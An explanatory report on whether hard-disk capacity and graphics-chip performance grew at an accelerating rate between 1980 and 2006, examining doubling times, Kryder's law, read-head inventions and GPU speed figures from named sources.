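# Did the growth of computer storage and graphics from 1980 to 2006 show an accelerating trend that would continue?

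## What does it mean to say that computer hardware is accelerating?

Computer hardware is the physical part of a computer, including the processor that does calculations, the memory that holds work in progress, the disk that stores files, and the graphics chip that draws the screen. All of these improved enormously between 1980 and 2006. Hard disks for personal computers grew from about 5 megabytes to 750 gigabytes, a factor of 150,000, and graphics chips gained speed faster than processors did. (A byte holds about one letter of text, a megabyte is a million bytes, and a gigabyte is a billion bytes.) Many people who lived through those years came to believe that computing was accelerating and would keep accelerating. Whether they were right depends partly on what "accelerating" means, and people have used the word in at least three ways.

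### The argument from two machines

The everyday version of the argument compares an old computer with a new one. Guenther's *Milestone or Millstone?* looks back 25 years to an Apple II+ with 48 kilobytes of memory and a 120-kilobyte floppy drive, bought when no hard disks were available for it. ABC News's *1988 vs. 2008* compares computers twenty years apart, the later one a $1,000 PC with a 750-gigabyte drive, and predicts fridges that write grocery lists.

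The growth from 1980 to 2006 makes it easy to infer that the next 26 years must bring at least as much. Florida State University's *Moore's Law*, a course page from 2000, asked students how far computing had come in 15 years and how different it would be in 2015, then answered, "We will not recognize it." In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a bolder forecast. He expected another twenty years of progress, at the pace of 2000, in fourteen years, and the same again in seven.

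But "as much" can mean the same amount or the same multiple. A hard disk that gained the same amount again by 2032 would hold about 1,500 gigabytes, while one that grew by the same multiple would hold more than 112 million. The argument sounds modest because listeners take it to mean the same amount, but the forecasts people base on it require the same multiple.

### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

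A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year, as money does at fixed interest. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, stays the same however large it becomes. In *Trends in Information Technology*, a web page from the mid-1990s, Aronsson used the comparison with interest to correct talk of "ever accelerating" computers, writing that many of the values increase at a constant rate.

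A device that becomes a thousand times better in ten years doubles in performance about once a year, because ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024. That is growth of about 100 per cent a year. If the same gain takes fifteen years, the device doubles about every 18 months, or improves by 59 per cent a year. If it takes twenty years, the device doubles about every two years, or improves by 41 per cent a year. In general, a quantity that grows by a fraction *r* each year doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

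Growth rates can also be calculated for real machines. For a school science fair, Lincoln Cannon (2008), in *My son asks, what will computers be like in 2033?*, helped his son tabulate one computer for each year from 1972 to 2007. A Tandy TRS-80 of 1980 carried out 500,000 instructions per second for every $1,000 of its inflation-adjusted price, and a Dell of 2006 carried out about 10.4 billion. That is a gain of nearly 21,000 times, which means doubling every 1.8 years or growing 47 per cent a year. Starting from the 1981 IBM PC, which was slower and cost more, gives 60 per cent a year. Cannon's son concluded that computers in 2033 may be as powerful as human brains.

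On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks nearly flat for a long time and then shoots upward. Kurzweil calls the apparent turning point the "knee of the curve", but its position depends on the chart's vertical scale, and the exponential itself has no such point. On a logarithmic chart, equal steps up the vertical axis stand for equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000), so exponential growth makes a straight line, and a faster rate makes a steeper line. The line bends up if the percentage growth rate rises and down if it falls.

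A logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Its proportional growth rate is *k*(1 − *y*/*K*), where *k* is the starting rate, *y* the present size and *K* the ceiling. A quantity that follows this curve still grows at 99 per cent of its starting rate when it reaches 1 per cent of the ceiling, and at half its starting rate when it reaches half the ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, the early part of the curve therefore looks like a straight line, even though growth is already slowing. The textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* treats S-curves as the usual course of a technology and exponential growth as usually unsustainable, with Moore's law as an important exception so far.

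Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, put the doubling time at one year in 1965 and revised it to two in 1975. The revision lowered the growth rate from 100 per cent a year to 41 per cent, but the slower rate still gives a thousandfold gain in twenty years. Popular versions often give the doubling time as 18 months, or substitute speed or price for the number of transistors. Arnold Kling, in *The Pessimist*, quotes the researcher Ilkka Tuomi's complaint that most discussions of the law are historically inaccurate and extend it far beyond the evidence.

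### Three things people call acceleration

In the weakest sense, hardware is accelerating if each year's gain is larger than the previous year's. Gray (1999) pointed out in *What Next?* that if storage doubles every 18 months, the next 18 months will bring as much new storage as all the storage ever built. Kurzweil (2001) noted in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the industry took ninety years to deliver its first million instructions per second for $1,000 and now added that much every day. Steady doubling is enough to produce both results. After 1, 2, 4 and 8 comes 16, which is more than all the earlier numbers together. Growth slower than exponential can also meet this definition. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 rise by 3, 5, 7 and 9, while their percentage growth falls from 300% to 56%.

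In the strict sense, hardware is accelerating when its growth is superexponential, which means the yearly percentage increase rises, so doubling times shrink. Two hypothetical disk drives show how much the two meanings can differ.

| Year | Drive A (GB) | Gain (GB) | Growth | Drive B (GB) | Gain (GB) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | – | 1,000 | – | – |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 1,400 | 400 | 40% |
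| 2 | 3,600 | 1,600 | 80% | 2,240 | 840 | 60% |
| 3 | 5,760 | 2,160 | 60% | 4,032 | 1,792 | 80% |
| 4 | 8,064 | 2,304 | 40% | 8,064 | 4,032 | 100% |

Drive A gains more gigabytes every year, but its percentage growth rate is falling. If it grew by 20 per cent the next year, it would add only 1,613 gigabytes, less than the year before. Drive B's growth is superexponential, meaning that its percentage growth rate is rising. Yet both drives show the same eightfold improvement between year 0 and year 4. Comparing a computer from 1980 with one from 2006 likewise gives only the average growth rate over 26 years, not whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

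Different uses of the word "exponential" have confused at least one dispute. Tuomi had criticised claims that computing followed exponential trends, and Kurzweil replied by contrasting a computer he used in 1967, which cost several million dollars, with a far faster one he had recently bought for $2,000. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber (2014) point out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that Tuomi had never denied the improvement. He was using "exponential" in a stricter sense than Kurzweil was.

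Kurzweil and Gray also made the strict claim that the growth rate itself was rising, based on how much calculation a dollar buys. Gray estimated that this amount doubled every seven years before the transistor, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. Kurzweil estimated that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Their estimates agree for the end of the century but differ by more than a factor of two for its first half, so how sharp the acceleration looks depends heavily on a few early machines. Gray's estimates also show steady growth after 1985, with no further acceleration.

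*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested the strict claim on six measures of storage, data transmission and calculation. It rejected a constant growth rate for all six, and their doubling times shrank. However, five of the series begin in the nineteenth century, and the data fitted two periods of constant growth, the later one faster, about as well as they fitted a continuously rising growth rate. The result is much more informative about the long run than about the 26 years after 1980.

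In the loosest sense, acceleration means that the effects of computing on daily life arrive faster and faster. The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, accepted a thousandfold gain over twenty years but saw two possible outcomes. Computers might do mostly the same jobs, very fast and almost free, in which case their contribution to economic growth would fade towards zero. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, as they had taken over photography and music, and each would start to improve at the pace of computing. The outcome depends on demand. If a 1 per cent fall in the price of computing leads people to buy more than 1 per cent more of it, computing takes a growing share of the economy; if less, its share shrinks. Quiggin judged that the increase in purchases would be only slightly more than 1 per cent.

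Quiggin also thought faster machines might bring only modest benefits, because in problems such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement in quality can require multiplying the computing power. Exponential growth in hardware then yields roughly linear improvement in results. Outside computing, he thought change had "slowed to a crawl", and Americans were spending more time in the car than a generation earlier.

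### Which hardware, and which number

Computer hardware can improve in capacity, storage density, cost per unit of storage or calculation, work done per second, or the time it keeps a user waiting, and each of these can follow a different trend. *The Next 20 Years* (Coffee, 2001) compared the PC of 1981 with that of 2001 and found that storage had grown by 80 per cent a year, memory by more than 45 per cent and processor clock speed by almost 30 per cent. Over twenty years, those rates compound to increases of roughly 125,000-fold, 2,000-fold and 170-fold. Coffee also complained that the PC still took too long to start up and be ready for use.

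Price and density also improve at different rates. According to *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, the density of both chips and magnetic storage was rising 1.6-fold a year in 1997, or about a hundredfold per decade, while the price of a complete system improved by only some 20 per cent a year, because packaging and distribution costs do not fall as transistors shrink. Memory speed improves more slowly still. NPTEL's *Brief History of Computer Evolution*, a set of Indian course notes, gives yearly gains of about 20 per cent for processor clock rate and 10 per cent for memory speed. Over 26 years, those rates would multiply clock rate by about 114 and memory speed by about 12, so a processor would spend more and more of its time waiting for data.

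Growth rates for different hardware measures also change at different times. Muehlhauser and Rieber show that clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004, while the number of transistors per chip continued to do so. They also report that memory chips quadrupled in capacity every three years for two decades, but only doubled every two years from 1998. Their growth rate fell from about 59 per cent a year to 41, yet the chips still gained more bits each year than the year before.

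Graphics chips seem to offer the best case for acceleration, but a short doubling time is not enough to show it. A Brown University lecture slide (2005) has their power doubling every six months, compared with 18 months for transistor density. *What is Accelerating Change?* (2004), a page from the Accelerating Change 2004 conference, says they had beaten the 18-month pace for at least eight years. Even if both are right, a chip that doubles in power every six months, year after year, is growing exponentially at a constant rate. That rate is higher than the processor's, but it is not increasing, so the growth is not accelerating in the strict sense.

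### Three claims to test

People concluded from the years 1980 to 2006 that computer storage and graphics had grown fast, that their growth was accelerating, and that the acceleration would continue. Each claim needs different evidence. Two reliable measurements of the same quantity, one from each end of the period, are enough to show that growth was fast. Showing that it was accelerating also requires measurements from the years in between, and these must show doubling times getting shorter.

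The claim that growth would continue is harder to establish, because measurements made by 2006 cannot settle it. Supporting it takes a physical or economic reason for the trend to hold, and then the record of what happened next. Proof that the growth rate was rising would not help much, and may even be a reason to doubt that growth would continue. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, follows a series of shrinking doubling times and finds that after about 27 years a doubling would take roughly eight hours. Nagy and colleagues, whose best-known curve reaches infinity at a finite date, asked in light of their own results whether the trends were sustainable. Gray, in the same lecture in which he said progress seemed to be accelerating, reminded his audience that gut bacteria double every 20 minutes until something stops them.

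## How much did disk storage improve between 1980 and 2006?

Seagate, an American maker of hard disks, sold a 5-megabyte drive in 1980 and a 750-gigabyte drive in 2006, a 150,000-fold increase in capacity. The growth rate rose in two steps during the 1990s but had fallen again by 2006.

### How a hard disk stores a bit

A hard disk drive contains one or more rigid platters, coated with magnetic material, that spin thousands of times a minute. An arm moves a tiny electromagnet, called the head, across each surface. To write, the drive sends a current through the head's coil, and the magnetic field that leaks from a gap in the head magnetises a small patch of the coating in one of two directions. The patches lie along circular tracks, and the drive reads the data by sensing their magnetism as they pass under the head.

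Areal density is the number of bits stored per square inch of disk surface, which equals the number of bits per inch of track multiplied by the number of tracks per inch of radius. According to Seagate's *ST506 Product Manual* (1983), the company's 5-megabyte drive had 7,690 bits per inch and 255 tracks per inch, or about 1.96 megabits per square inch.

The head must fly closer to the platter to read and write smaller patches. Touching the platter would destroy data, so the head rides on a thin film of air. Legg (2004), in *Disk Drive Science*, a short history written to accompany a lecture, gives the gap as 20 micrometres in IBM's first disk drive, in the 1950s, and 20 nanometres, a thousandth as much, in common drives of 2004.

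### From 5 megabytes to 750 gigabytes

Mark Kryder, then a senior engineer at Seagate, compared old and new drives at a conference in November 2006. The figures below come from his *Seventy Years of Disk Drives* (Kryder, 2006). The Cheetah was an enterprise drive, built for servers and speed, while the 750-gigabyte drive was a consumer model.

| | ST506 (1979) | Cheetah 15K.5 (2006) | Consumer drive (2006) |
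|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 5 MB | 300 GB | 750 GB |
| Platters | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Areal density, per square inch | 1.9 megabits | 108 gigabits | 133 gigabits |
| Price | $1,500 | under $1,420 | – |
| Price per megabyte | $300 | under $0.0047 | – |
| Turns per minute | 3,600 | 15,000 | 7,200 |
| Transfer rate | 5 MB/s (a misprint) | 125 MB/s | 116 MB/s |
| Average seek time | 85 ms | 3.5 ms reading, 4.0 writing | – |

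Disk capacity rose 150,000-fold in 27 years, an average growth rate of about 55 per cent a year (1.55^27 ≈ 150,000). That increase is a little over 17 doublings, or one about every 19 months.

Kryder dated the ST506 to 1979, but the Computer History Museum's *Seagate 5.25-inch HDD becomes PC standard* gives 1980, which changes the growth rate slightly. Over 26 years the same gain comes to 58 per cent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. With either date, the rate is well below the 80 per cent a year that Coffee reported for PC storage between 1981 and 2001. Coffee probably started from a floppy disk, since IBM did not put a hard disk in a PC until the later XT model.

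Areal density improved 70,000-fold between the ST506 and the consumer drive, or 51 per cent a year. Most of the remaining factor of two in capacity came from using four platters instead of two. The smaller platters reduced capacity only a little, because the ST506 had left so much of its surface unused. Its 153 tracks, at 255 to the inch, filled a band only 0.6 inches wide.

The price of a megabyte fell by a factor of about 63,000, so the storage that a dollar buys grew by about 51 per cent a year too. The price of a megabyte therefore fell by about a third each year, since it falls by *g*/(1 + *g*) when storage per dollar grows by a fraction *g*. StorageNewsletter's *5.25-Inch HDDs at Comdex/Fall'89* also gives the price of the ST506 as $1,500. These prices are not adjusted for inflation, which would make the fall steeper.

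The two drives cost about the same, so density accounts for nearly all of the fall in price per gigabyte between them. *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (DSHR's Blog, 2013) reports a lower estimate by Daniel Rosenthal, who attributed about three quarters of the fall in price per gigabyte to density. Part of the gap may arise because the Cheetah is an enterprise drive, which costs more per gigabyte. A comparison with a cheap consumer model would show a larger fall in price for much the same gain in density.

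Starting from the ST506 also overstates the improvement because it was a small, cheap drive, and larger machines already stored bits more densely. According to the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in*, an IBM drive had reached 0.78 megabits per square inch by 1971, and density then grew by around 25 per cent a year for two decades. That implies close to 6 megabits per square inch by 1980, three times the ST506's density. From that starting point, density grew by about 47 per cent a year to 2006. The rest of the ST506's apparent gain came from personal computer drives catching up with those in larger machines.

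### Did the growth rate rise?

These averages don't show how growth varied in the years between. IBM's Grochowski and Halem, in *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems*, plotted areal density from 1956 to 2003. Growth rose from 25 per cent a year to 60 per cent and then to 100 per cent, and the increases coincided with new kinds of read head. Legg gives almost the same rates for the first two stages, 23 per cent a year through the 1970s and 1980s and 60 per cent afterwards.

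According to the textbook chapter *Appendix D Storage Systems*, the annual doubling lasted from 1997 to about 2003. Growth then slowed. Kryder put it at 40 per cent a year in 2006, and Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn calculated 39 per cent a year for 2003 to 2011 in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) reported 30 to 40 per cent a year for the three years to late 2008.

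| Period | Yearly growth in areal density | Doubling time | Gain if the rate lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 to 1991 | about 25% | 3.1 years | 9-fold |
| 1991 to 1997 | about 60% | 1.5 years | 110-fold |
| 1997 to about 2003 | about 100% | 1 year | 1,000-fold |
| About 2003 to 2006 | about 40% | 2.1 years | 29-fold |

Compounding these rates gives a rough check on them. Starting from 0.78 megabits per square inch in 1971, they imply 68 megabits in 1991, 1.1 gigabits in 1997, 73 gigabits in 2003 and about 200 gigabits in 2006. The actual density in 2006 was 133 gigabits, so the rates overstate growth somewhere, most likely in the period of annual doubling. Grochowski and Halem expected heads capable of 100 gigabits per square inch in the near future, which they put at two or three times the density of drives then in production. Those drives therefore stored 33 to 50 gigabits per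 square inch. Doubling every year from 1997 would reach that range in five years and exceed it in six.

Disk density grew faster than exponentially for most of the period, though its growth rate rose in steps. Forecasts from the mid-1990s that assumed a constant rate were too low. In APS News' *Researchers Explore Alternatives for Future Data Storage* (1995), Kryder expected 10 gigabits per square inch by 2001 if growth stayed at 60 per cent a year. IBM's Thompson and Best reported in *The future of magnetic data storage technology* that drives had already reached about that density in 2000.

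However, starting the record in 1980 exaggerates how much growth sped up. According to the Computer History Museum, density grew by 50 per cent a year between 1956 and 1971, so the 60 per cent annual growth of the early 1990s was partly a return to an older pace after two slow decades. Only the annual doubling around 2000 was clearly faster than any earlier growth, and it lasted about five years.

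Capacity is a worse guide to acceleration than density, because makers can also raise capacity by adding platters or using bigger ones. The result also depends on which drive is used as the midpoint. Tom's Hardware's *15 Years Of Hard Drive History* gives 130 megabytes as the largest capacity of 1991. On that figure, growth sped up from 31 per cent a year between 1979 and 1991 to 78 per cent a year between 1991 and 2006. But StorageNewsletter found 5.25-inch drives of up to 1.6 gigabytes, in the same format as the ST506, on show in 1989, so the 130-megabyte figure must describe ordinary desktop drives. With a 1.6-gigabyte drive as the midpoint, growth slowed from 78 per cent a year before 1989 to 44 per cent a year afterwards.

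### The inventions behind the faster growth

Early heads used one coil both to write and to read. As a magnetised patch moved past, it induced a small voltage in the coil. Legg explains that using one coil was a compromise, because a coil with few turns can reverse its field quickly for writing, while one with many turns picks up a stronger signal for reading. Shrinking the patches made reading harder because, as Thompson and Best point out, smaller patches induce weaker voltages, and the higher data rates that come with them let in more electronic noise.

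IBM removed the need for this compromise in 1991 with the magnetoresistive head, which still writes with a coil but reads with a thin metal film whose electrical resistance changes slightly in a magnetic field. The drive passes a current through the film and detects each patch on the platter as a change in resistance. Engineers could now design the two elements separately and make the reader narrower than the writer. This reduces the chance of picking up part of the neighbouring track, so the tracks can sit closer together.

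The giant magnetoresistive head, which reached drives in 1997, uses a much stronger version of the effect. Peter Grünberg in Germany and Albert Fert in France independently discovered this stronger effect in the late 1980s, in stacks of very thin metal layers, but only at extremely low temperatures and in strong magnetic fields. Researchers at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California then found a structure that worked at room temperature and that factories could make.

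That structure, the spin valve, is a layer of a metal such as copper between two magnetic layers. An adjacent material fixes the direction of one magnetic layer's magnetisation, while the other's turns with the field of the patch passing beneath it. Electrons have a property called spin, which can be up or down. When the two layers are magnetised in the same direction, electrons of one spin pass through both without scattering, and resistance is low. When they are magnetised in opposite directions, each layer scatters electrons of a different spin, and resistance rises. This change in resistance lets the sensor detect which way a much smaller patch is magnetised.

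Besides read heads, Thompson and Best credit the faster growth to competition from independent makers of heads and platters, and to a shift of technical leadership to small drives, which had shorter design cycles. They also suggest that IBM had sped up the whole industry by choosing to compete on technology, so growth of 60 per cent a year might be more than a normal market would produce. The IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording* adds an earlier advance, a hard carbon coating of the mid-1980s that made platters durable.

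Legg calculates that if disk density had kept growing at 23 per cent a year, memory chips would have overtaken disks in density in the mid-1990s, and disks would have become a niche product, as vacuum tubes did. Instead, growth sped up, and by 2004 disks stored bits about a hundred times more densely than chips. A forecaster in 1988 with an accurate chart of both trends would have had good reason to predict that chips would replace hard disks.

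Engineers also predicted the slowdown. Thompson and Best expected trouble within five years, as magnetic grains approached the size at which heat alone can flip their magnetization. They thought growth would return to a slower rate rather than stop suddenly. Grochowski and Halem wrote, while density was still doubling every year, that the pace "must surely slow".

### Disks grew much faster than they sped up

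An error in Kryder's table understates how much disk speed improved. The table lists the ST506's transfer rate, the speed at which data comes off the platter, as 5 megabytes per second, which would make the gain by 2006 only 25-fold. Seagate's manual gives the rate as 5 mega*bits* per second, which is 0.625 megabytes per second because a byte is eight bits. Each track held 10,416 bytes before formatting and the platter turned 60 times a second, which also gives about 625,000 bytes per second.

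The correct gain is 200-fold for the Cheetah and about 186-fold for the consumer drive. That is still only 21 or 22 per cent a year, a doubling every three and a half years, against 19 months for capacity. (The table has a second slip, outside the ST506's column. Kryder priced IBM's 1956 drive at $1,000 per megabyte, but $50,000 for 5 megabytes is $10,000.)

Seek time, the time an arm takes to reach the right track, improved even less. It fell from 85 milliseconds to 3.5 in the Cheetah, a gain of 24 times or about 13 per cent a year. The drive must then wait for the data to rotate into position, which takes half a turn on average, and that delay fell only from 8.3 milliseconds to 2. Both figures overstate the improvement in ordinary PCs, which did not use the Cheetah. Tom's Hardware measured an average access time of about 27 milliseconds on a drive from 1991 and gave 8 to 15 milliseconds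 as typical for 3.5-inch drives in 2006.

In *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing* (2004), the Berkeley computer scientist Patterson found the same ordering in another pair of drives, from 1983 and 2003. Capacity had improved 2,500-fold, transfer rate 140-fold and delay only eightfold. He found a similar gap between transfer rate and delay in processors, memory chips and networks.

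The reason is geometric. If engineers halve every dimension of the recorded patches, twice as many bits fit along each inch of track and twice as many tracks fit in each inch of radius, so density rises fourfold. At a given rotation speed, the data rate only doubles, because only the bits along the track pass under the head. Access time does not improve, because the arm still has to move across the platter and the platter still has to turn.

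Density rose 70,000-fold between the ST506 and the consumer drive, and the square root of that is about 265. Transfer rate rose less than 265-fold, even though the newer platters spun twice as fast, partly because platters had shrunk and less track passed under the head on each turn. Designers had also increased tracks per inch faster than bits per inch. The ST506 had 30 times as many bits per inch as tracks per inch, while Patterson's 2003 drive had only about eight times as many.

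Bigger drives therefore took longer to read. The ST506 had 612 tracks and read one per revolution, so it could read its full contents in about ten seconds, not counting arm movement. In Tom's Hardware's tests, reading a single platter took 37 seconds on the 1991 drive and 52 minutes on the 750-gigabyte drive of 2006. At its measured average of 64 megabytes a second, reading the whole 2006 drive would take more than three hours.

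Drives improved even less at handling random requests, which require the arm to move each time. StorageMojo's *Architecting the Internet Data Center Pt II* (2006) compares a 1981 drive the size of a washing machine with Seagate's 750-gigabyte model. The old drive could handle about 50 random requests a second and the new one 110, an improvement of roughly 3 per cent a year over 25 years. Per gigabyte stored, the new drive could handle only one seven-hundredth as many requests a second.

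Drive speed also accelerated. Grochowski and Halem found that transfer rates of server drives rose by less than 10 per cent a year before 1991 and by 40 per cent a year afterwards, helped by the same new heads. They also reported that the number of requests a drive could handle grew by about 25 per cent a year after 1990. That figure comes from a model that includes memory buffers inside the drive, which can answer some requests without moving the arm.

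### The two versions of Kryder's law

The growth of disk density got a popular name in August 2005, when Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* profiled Kryder as a counterpart to Gordon Moore. The article described a thousandfold increase in density "inside of a decade and a half", from around 100 megabits per square inch in 1990 to 110 gigabits in 2005. Its subtitle called the doubling of processor speed every 18 months a snail's pace by comparison, but a thousandfold gain in 15 years is also a doubling every 18 months.

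A faster version of the law later became common. Network Computing states it as a thousandfold increase every 10.5 years, or a doubling about every 13 months. The *Scientific American* article does not give this figure. The earlier version, a thousandfold increase in 15 years, amounts to growth of about 58 per cent a year, or 100-fold in a decade. The faster version amounts to about 93 per cent a year, or about 700-fold in a decade.

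The slower version is a fair average for 1990 to 2005, a period that includes years of 60 per cent growth, years of annual doubling and the beginning of the slowdown. The faster version fits only a few years around 2000. The article could lead a careless reader to the higher rate because it also mentions a 40-fold rise in density in four years. That rise is measured from drives on sale in 1990 to a target that Kryder's research centre at Carnegie Mellon University had met in a laboratory.

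By the time Kryder's law had a name, neither version of it described new drives. At the growth rate of 40 per cent a year that Kryder reported in 2006, a thousandfold increase takes more than 20 years.

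## How much did computer graphics improve between 1980 and 2006?

In 1982 a set of twelve chips for drawing 3D images did about 5 million calculations a second. In November 2006 the American company Nvidia released a single chip that did between 350 and 520 billion, depending on which of its circuits one counts. Speed therefore increased 70,000 to 100,000 times in 24 years, or about 60 per cent a year, close to the growth rate of disk capacity. People in the graphics industry usually quoted higher rates, up to a doubling every six months, but their figures covered shorter periods and often counted a different part of the work.

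### How a computer draws a 3D scene

Programs describe the objects in a 3D scene as thousands or millions of small triangles, which the hardware turns into a picture in a series of stages called the graphics pipeline. *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2005) divides the pipeline into geometry, rasterisation, shading and composition.

The geometry stage calculates where each corner, or vertex, of each triangle falls on the screen. It multiplies the vertex's coordinates by a grid of 16 numbers that describes the viewer's position and line of sight, using 16 multiplications and 12 additions. Then it divides by distance to create perspective. A point at sideways position *x* and distance *z* lands at (*x*/*z*) × *S* + *C*, where *C* is the centre of the picture and *S* is half its width. A point twice as far away therefore lands half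 as far from the centre. This stage traditionally also calculates the light falling on each vertex.

Rasterisation finds which pixels each triangle covers. Shading gives each of those pixels a colour, often by looking it up in a texture, an image wrapped over the surface. The depth buffer is memory that stores the distance from the viewer to whatever has already been drawn at each pixel. Composition compares the new distance with the stored one and keeps the nearer of the two.

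Each common measure of graphics speed covers only part of the work. Triangles or vertices per second measure the geometry stage, pixels per second (the fill rate) measure how fast the hardware can colour the screen, and FLOPS measure arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second, measures how fast the chip can fetch textures and store finished pixels.

A graphics pipeline can draw a scene only as fast as its slowest stage allows. *Evolution of High Performance Graphics Systems* (England, 1989) estimated that a pipeline built from the best parts then available could process 115,000 polygons a second in its geometry stage and 25,000 in its drawing stage, but only 19,000 in the step that prepared polygons for drawing. The drawing figure assumes polygons of 100 pixels each, and smaller polygons would have raised it without making the hardware any faster.

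### From workstations to PC cards

According to England, high-performance systems around 1979 had displays of 640 by 480 pixels. Even simple systems could write about 2.5 million pixels a second, enough to redraw such a screen about eight times a second. Geometry was a separate problem, and *The Geometry Engine* (Clark, 1982) presented a chip built for it.

Clark, who taught at Stanford and founded the workstation maker Silicon Graphics, put twelve copies of the chip in a row. Four transformed each point, up to six cut away whatever fell outside the view (one chip for each boundary), and two scaled the result to the screen. The row finished a point every 15 microseconds, or about 67,000 points a second, enough for 22,000 separate triangles. Clark expected that all twelve would eventually fit on one chip and run four times faster.

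Silicon Graphics then built a series of workstations, desk-sized or larger machines for engineers and film studios. *CS448 Lecture 1* (Akeley and Hanrahan, 2001), from a Stanford course, gives the speeds of four of them when drawing with a depth buffer.

| Year | Machine | Triangles per second | Growth per year | Pixels per second | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Iris 2000 | 800 | – | 100,000 | – |
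| 1988 | GTX | 135,000 | 3.6× | 40 million | 4.5× |
| 1992 | RealityEngine | 2 million | 2.0× | 380 million | 1.8× |
| 1996 | InfiniteReality | 12 million | 1.6× | 1,000 million | 1.3× |

Both growth rates fell in each interval, so neither accelerated in the strict sense. Much of the early burst came from reducing the slowdown caused by the depth test. The Iris 2000 drew 800 triangles a second with the depth test and 10,000 without it, while the GTX drew 135,000 either way. Without the depth test, triangle rates grew 1.9-fold a year from 1984 to 1988, about the same as in the next four years.

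Papers on the same two machines report lower speeds than the lecture because they describe textured triangles with smoothed edges, which take more work. *Reality Engine graphics* (Akeley, 1993) reported just over 1 million triangles and 240 million pixels a second for the RealityEngine. *InfiniteReality* (Montrym, Baum and colleagues, 1997) reported over 7 million triangles and 710 million pixels a second for the RealityEngine's successor. The growth between the two machines matches the lecture's figures, at 1.6-fold a year for triangles and 1.3-fold for pixels.

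Starting from the Iris 2000 makes progress look faster than it was at the top of the market. England describes a 1982 machine, the CVD-1, that used ordinary parts to draw 250,000 depth-buffered polygons a second. The best systems of 1989 were only starting to approach that rate. Over the 1980s, component speed roughly doubled and memory chips came to hold 64 times as much, but these gains went mostly into making systems smaller and cheaper. By 1989 a whole high-performance workstation cost as much as the CVD-1's graphics processor alone had.

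The same thing happened when graphics moved into ordinary PCs. Nvidia's Riva 128 of 1997 had 3.5 million transistors and, according to the IEEE Computer Society, filled 100 million pixels a second, which puts it between the Silicon Graphics machines of 1988 and 1992. The PC's main processor still did most of the geometry calculations.

Glaskowsky (2000), in *WinHEC Sees Great 3D*, calls Nvidia's GeForce 256 of 1999 the first graphics chip to include transform and lighting, the two main jobs of the geometry stage. Nvidia sold it as a "GPU", but Peddie (2017), in *How Did We Ever Live without GPUs?*, credits the abbreviation to another company, 3Dlabs, which used it in 1999 to mean "geometry processing unit".

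Nvidia rated its next chip, the GeForce2 GTS of 2000, at 25 million triangles a second. It could also fill 800 million pixels a second (four at a time, 200 million times a second). On paper, a single PC chip could draw twice as many triangles as the largest Silicon Graphics machine of 1996 and nearly as many pixels. By 2001, according to ACM SIGGRAPH's *The Eras of GPU Development* (2025), PCs had made expensive specialised graphics systems unnecessary.

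### The GeForce 8800 and the PlayStation 3

Nvidia's GeForce 8800 went on sale on 8 November 2006. Its development took four years and cost $475 million, according to Neowin's *History of the GPU*. *The NVIDIA GeForce 8800 GPU*, by Nvidia engineers Lindholm and Oberman (2007), reports that it had 681 million transistors, 104 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth and a speed of 576 gigaflops (billions of floating-point operations per second).

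That last number assumes 128 small processors, each doing three operations per tick of a 1.5-gigahertz clock (1.5 billion ticks a second). The 8800 GTX launched with a 1.35-gigahertz clock, according to PC Gamer's *From Voodoo to GeForce*, which lowers the total to 518 gigaflops. Researchers comparing chips usually counted only the main arithmetic units, which do one multiplication and one addition per tick. On that basis, the chip reached 346 gigaflops.

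Sony's PlayStation 3 came out the same month. *Ignoring Moore's Law* (Bau, 2006) gave its speed as 1.8 teraflops, more than three times Nvidia's figure for the GeForce 8800. But the console's graphics chip belonged to Nvidia's previous generation, whose fastest PC card, the 7900 GTX, reached 232 gigaflops. Sony's total makes sense only if it includes fixed circuits, such as those that blend texture colours, whose arithmetic a program cannot use for anything else. Charting this marketing figure next to the others would show a jump that never happened.

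Such totals were common. In 2000 the Canadian chip maker ATI advertised 1.5 billion texture lookups a second for a chip that could do 1.2 billion. ATI justified the higher figure on the grounds that the chip skipped about a fifth of the pixels, which were hidden behind other objects. Glaskowsky thought the claim debatable, but more conservative than those of some competitors.

### What the published growth rates cover

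The Silicon Graphics machines improved by an average factor of 2.2 a year from 1984 to 1996, in both triangles and pixels. A longer series, compiled by John Poulton of the University of North Carolina and reported by ACM SIGGRAPH, shows triangles per second growing by a factor of nearly 2.5 a year up to about 2000. Owens and colleagues put the yearly growth factor as of 2005 at 1.7 for pixels and 2.3 for vertices, compared with 1.4 for ordinary processors. *The Evolution of Computer Graphics* (Tamasi 2008), a talk by an Nvidia executive, gives yearly factors for 1998 to 2007 ranging from 1.6 for memory bandwidth to 2.3 for FLOPS.

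| Measure | Source and span | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain if the rate lasted 26 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles per second | Poulton, in ACM SIGGRAPH, to about 2000 | nearly 2.5× | 9 months | 22 billion-fold |
| Vertices per second | Owens and colleagues, to 2005 | 2.3× | 10 months | 2.5 billion-fold |
| FLOPS | Tamasi, 1998 to 2007 | 2.3× | 10 months | 2.5 billion-fold |
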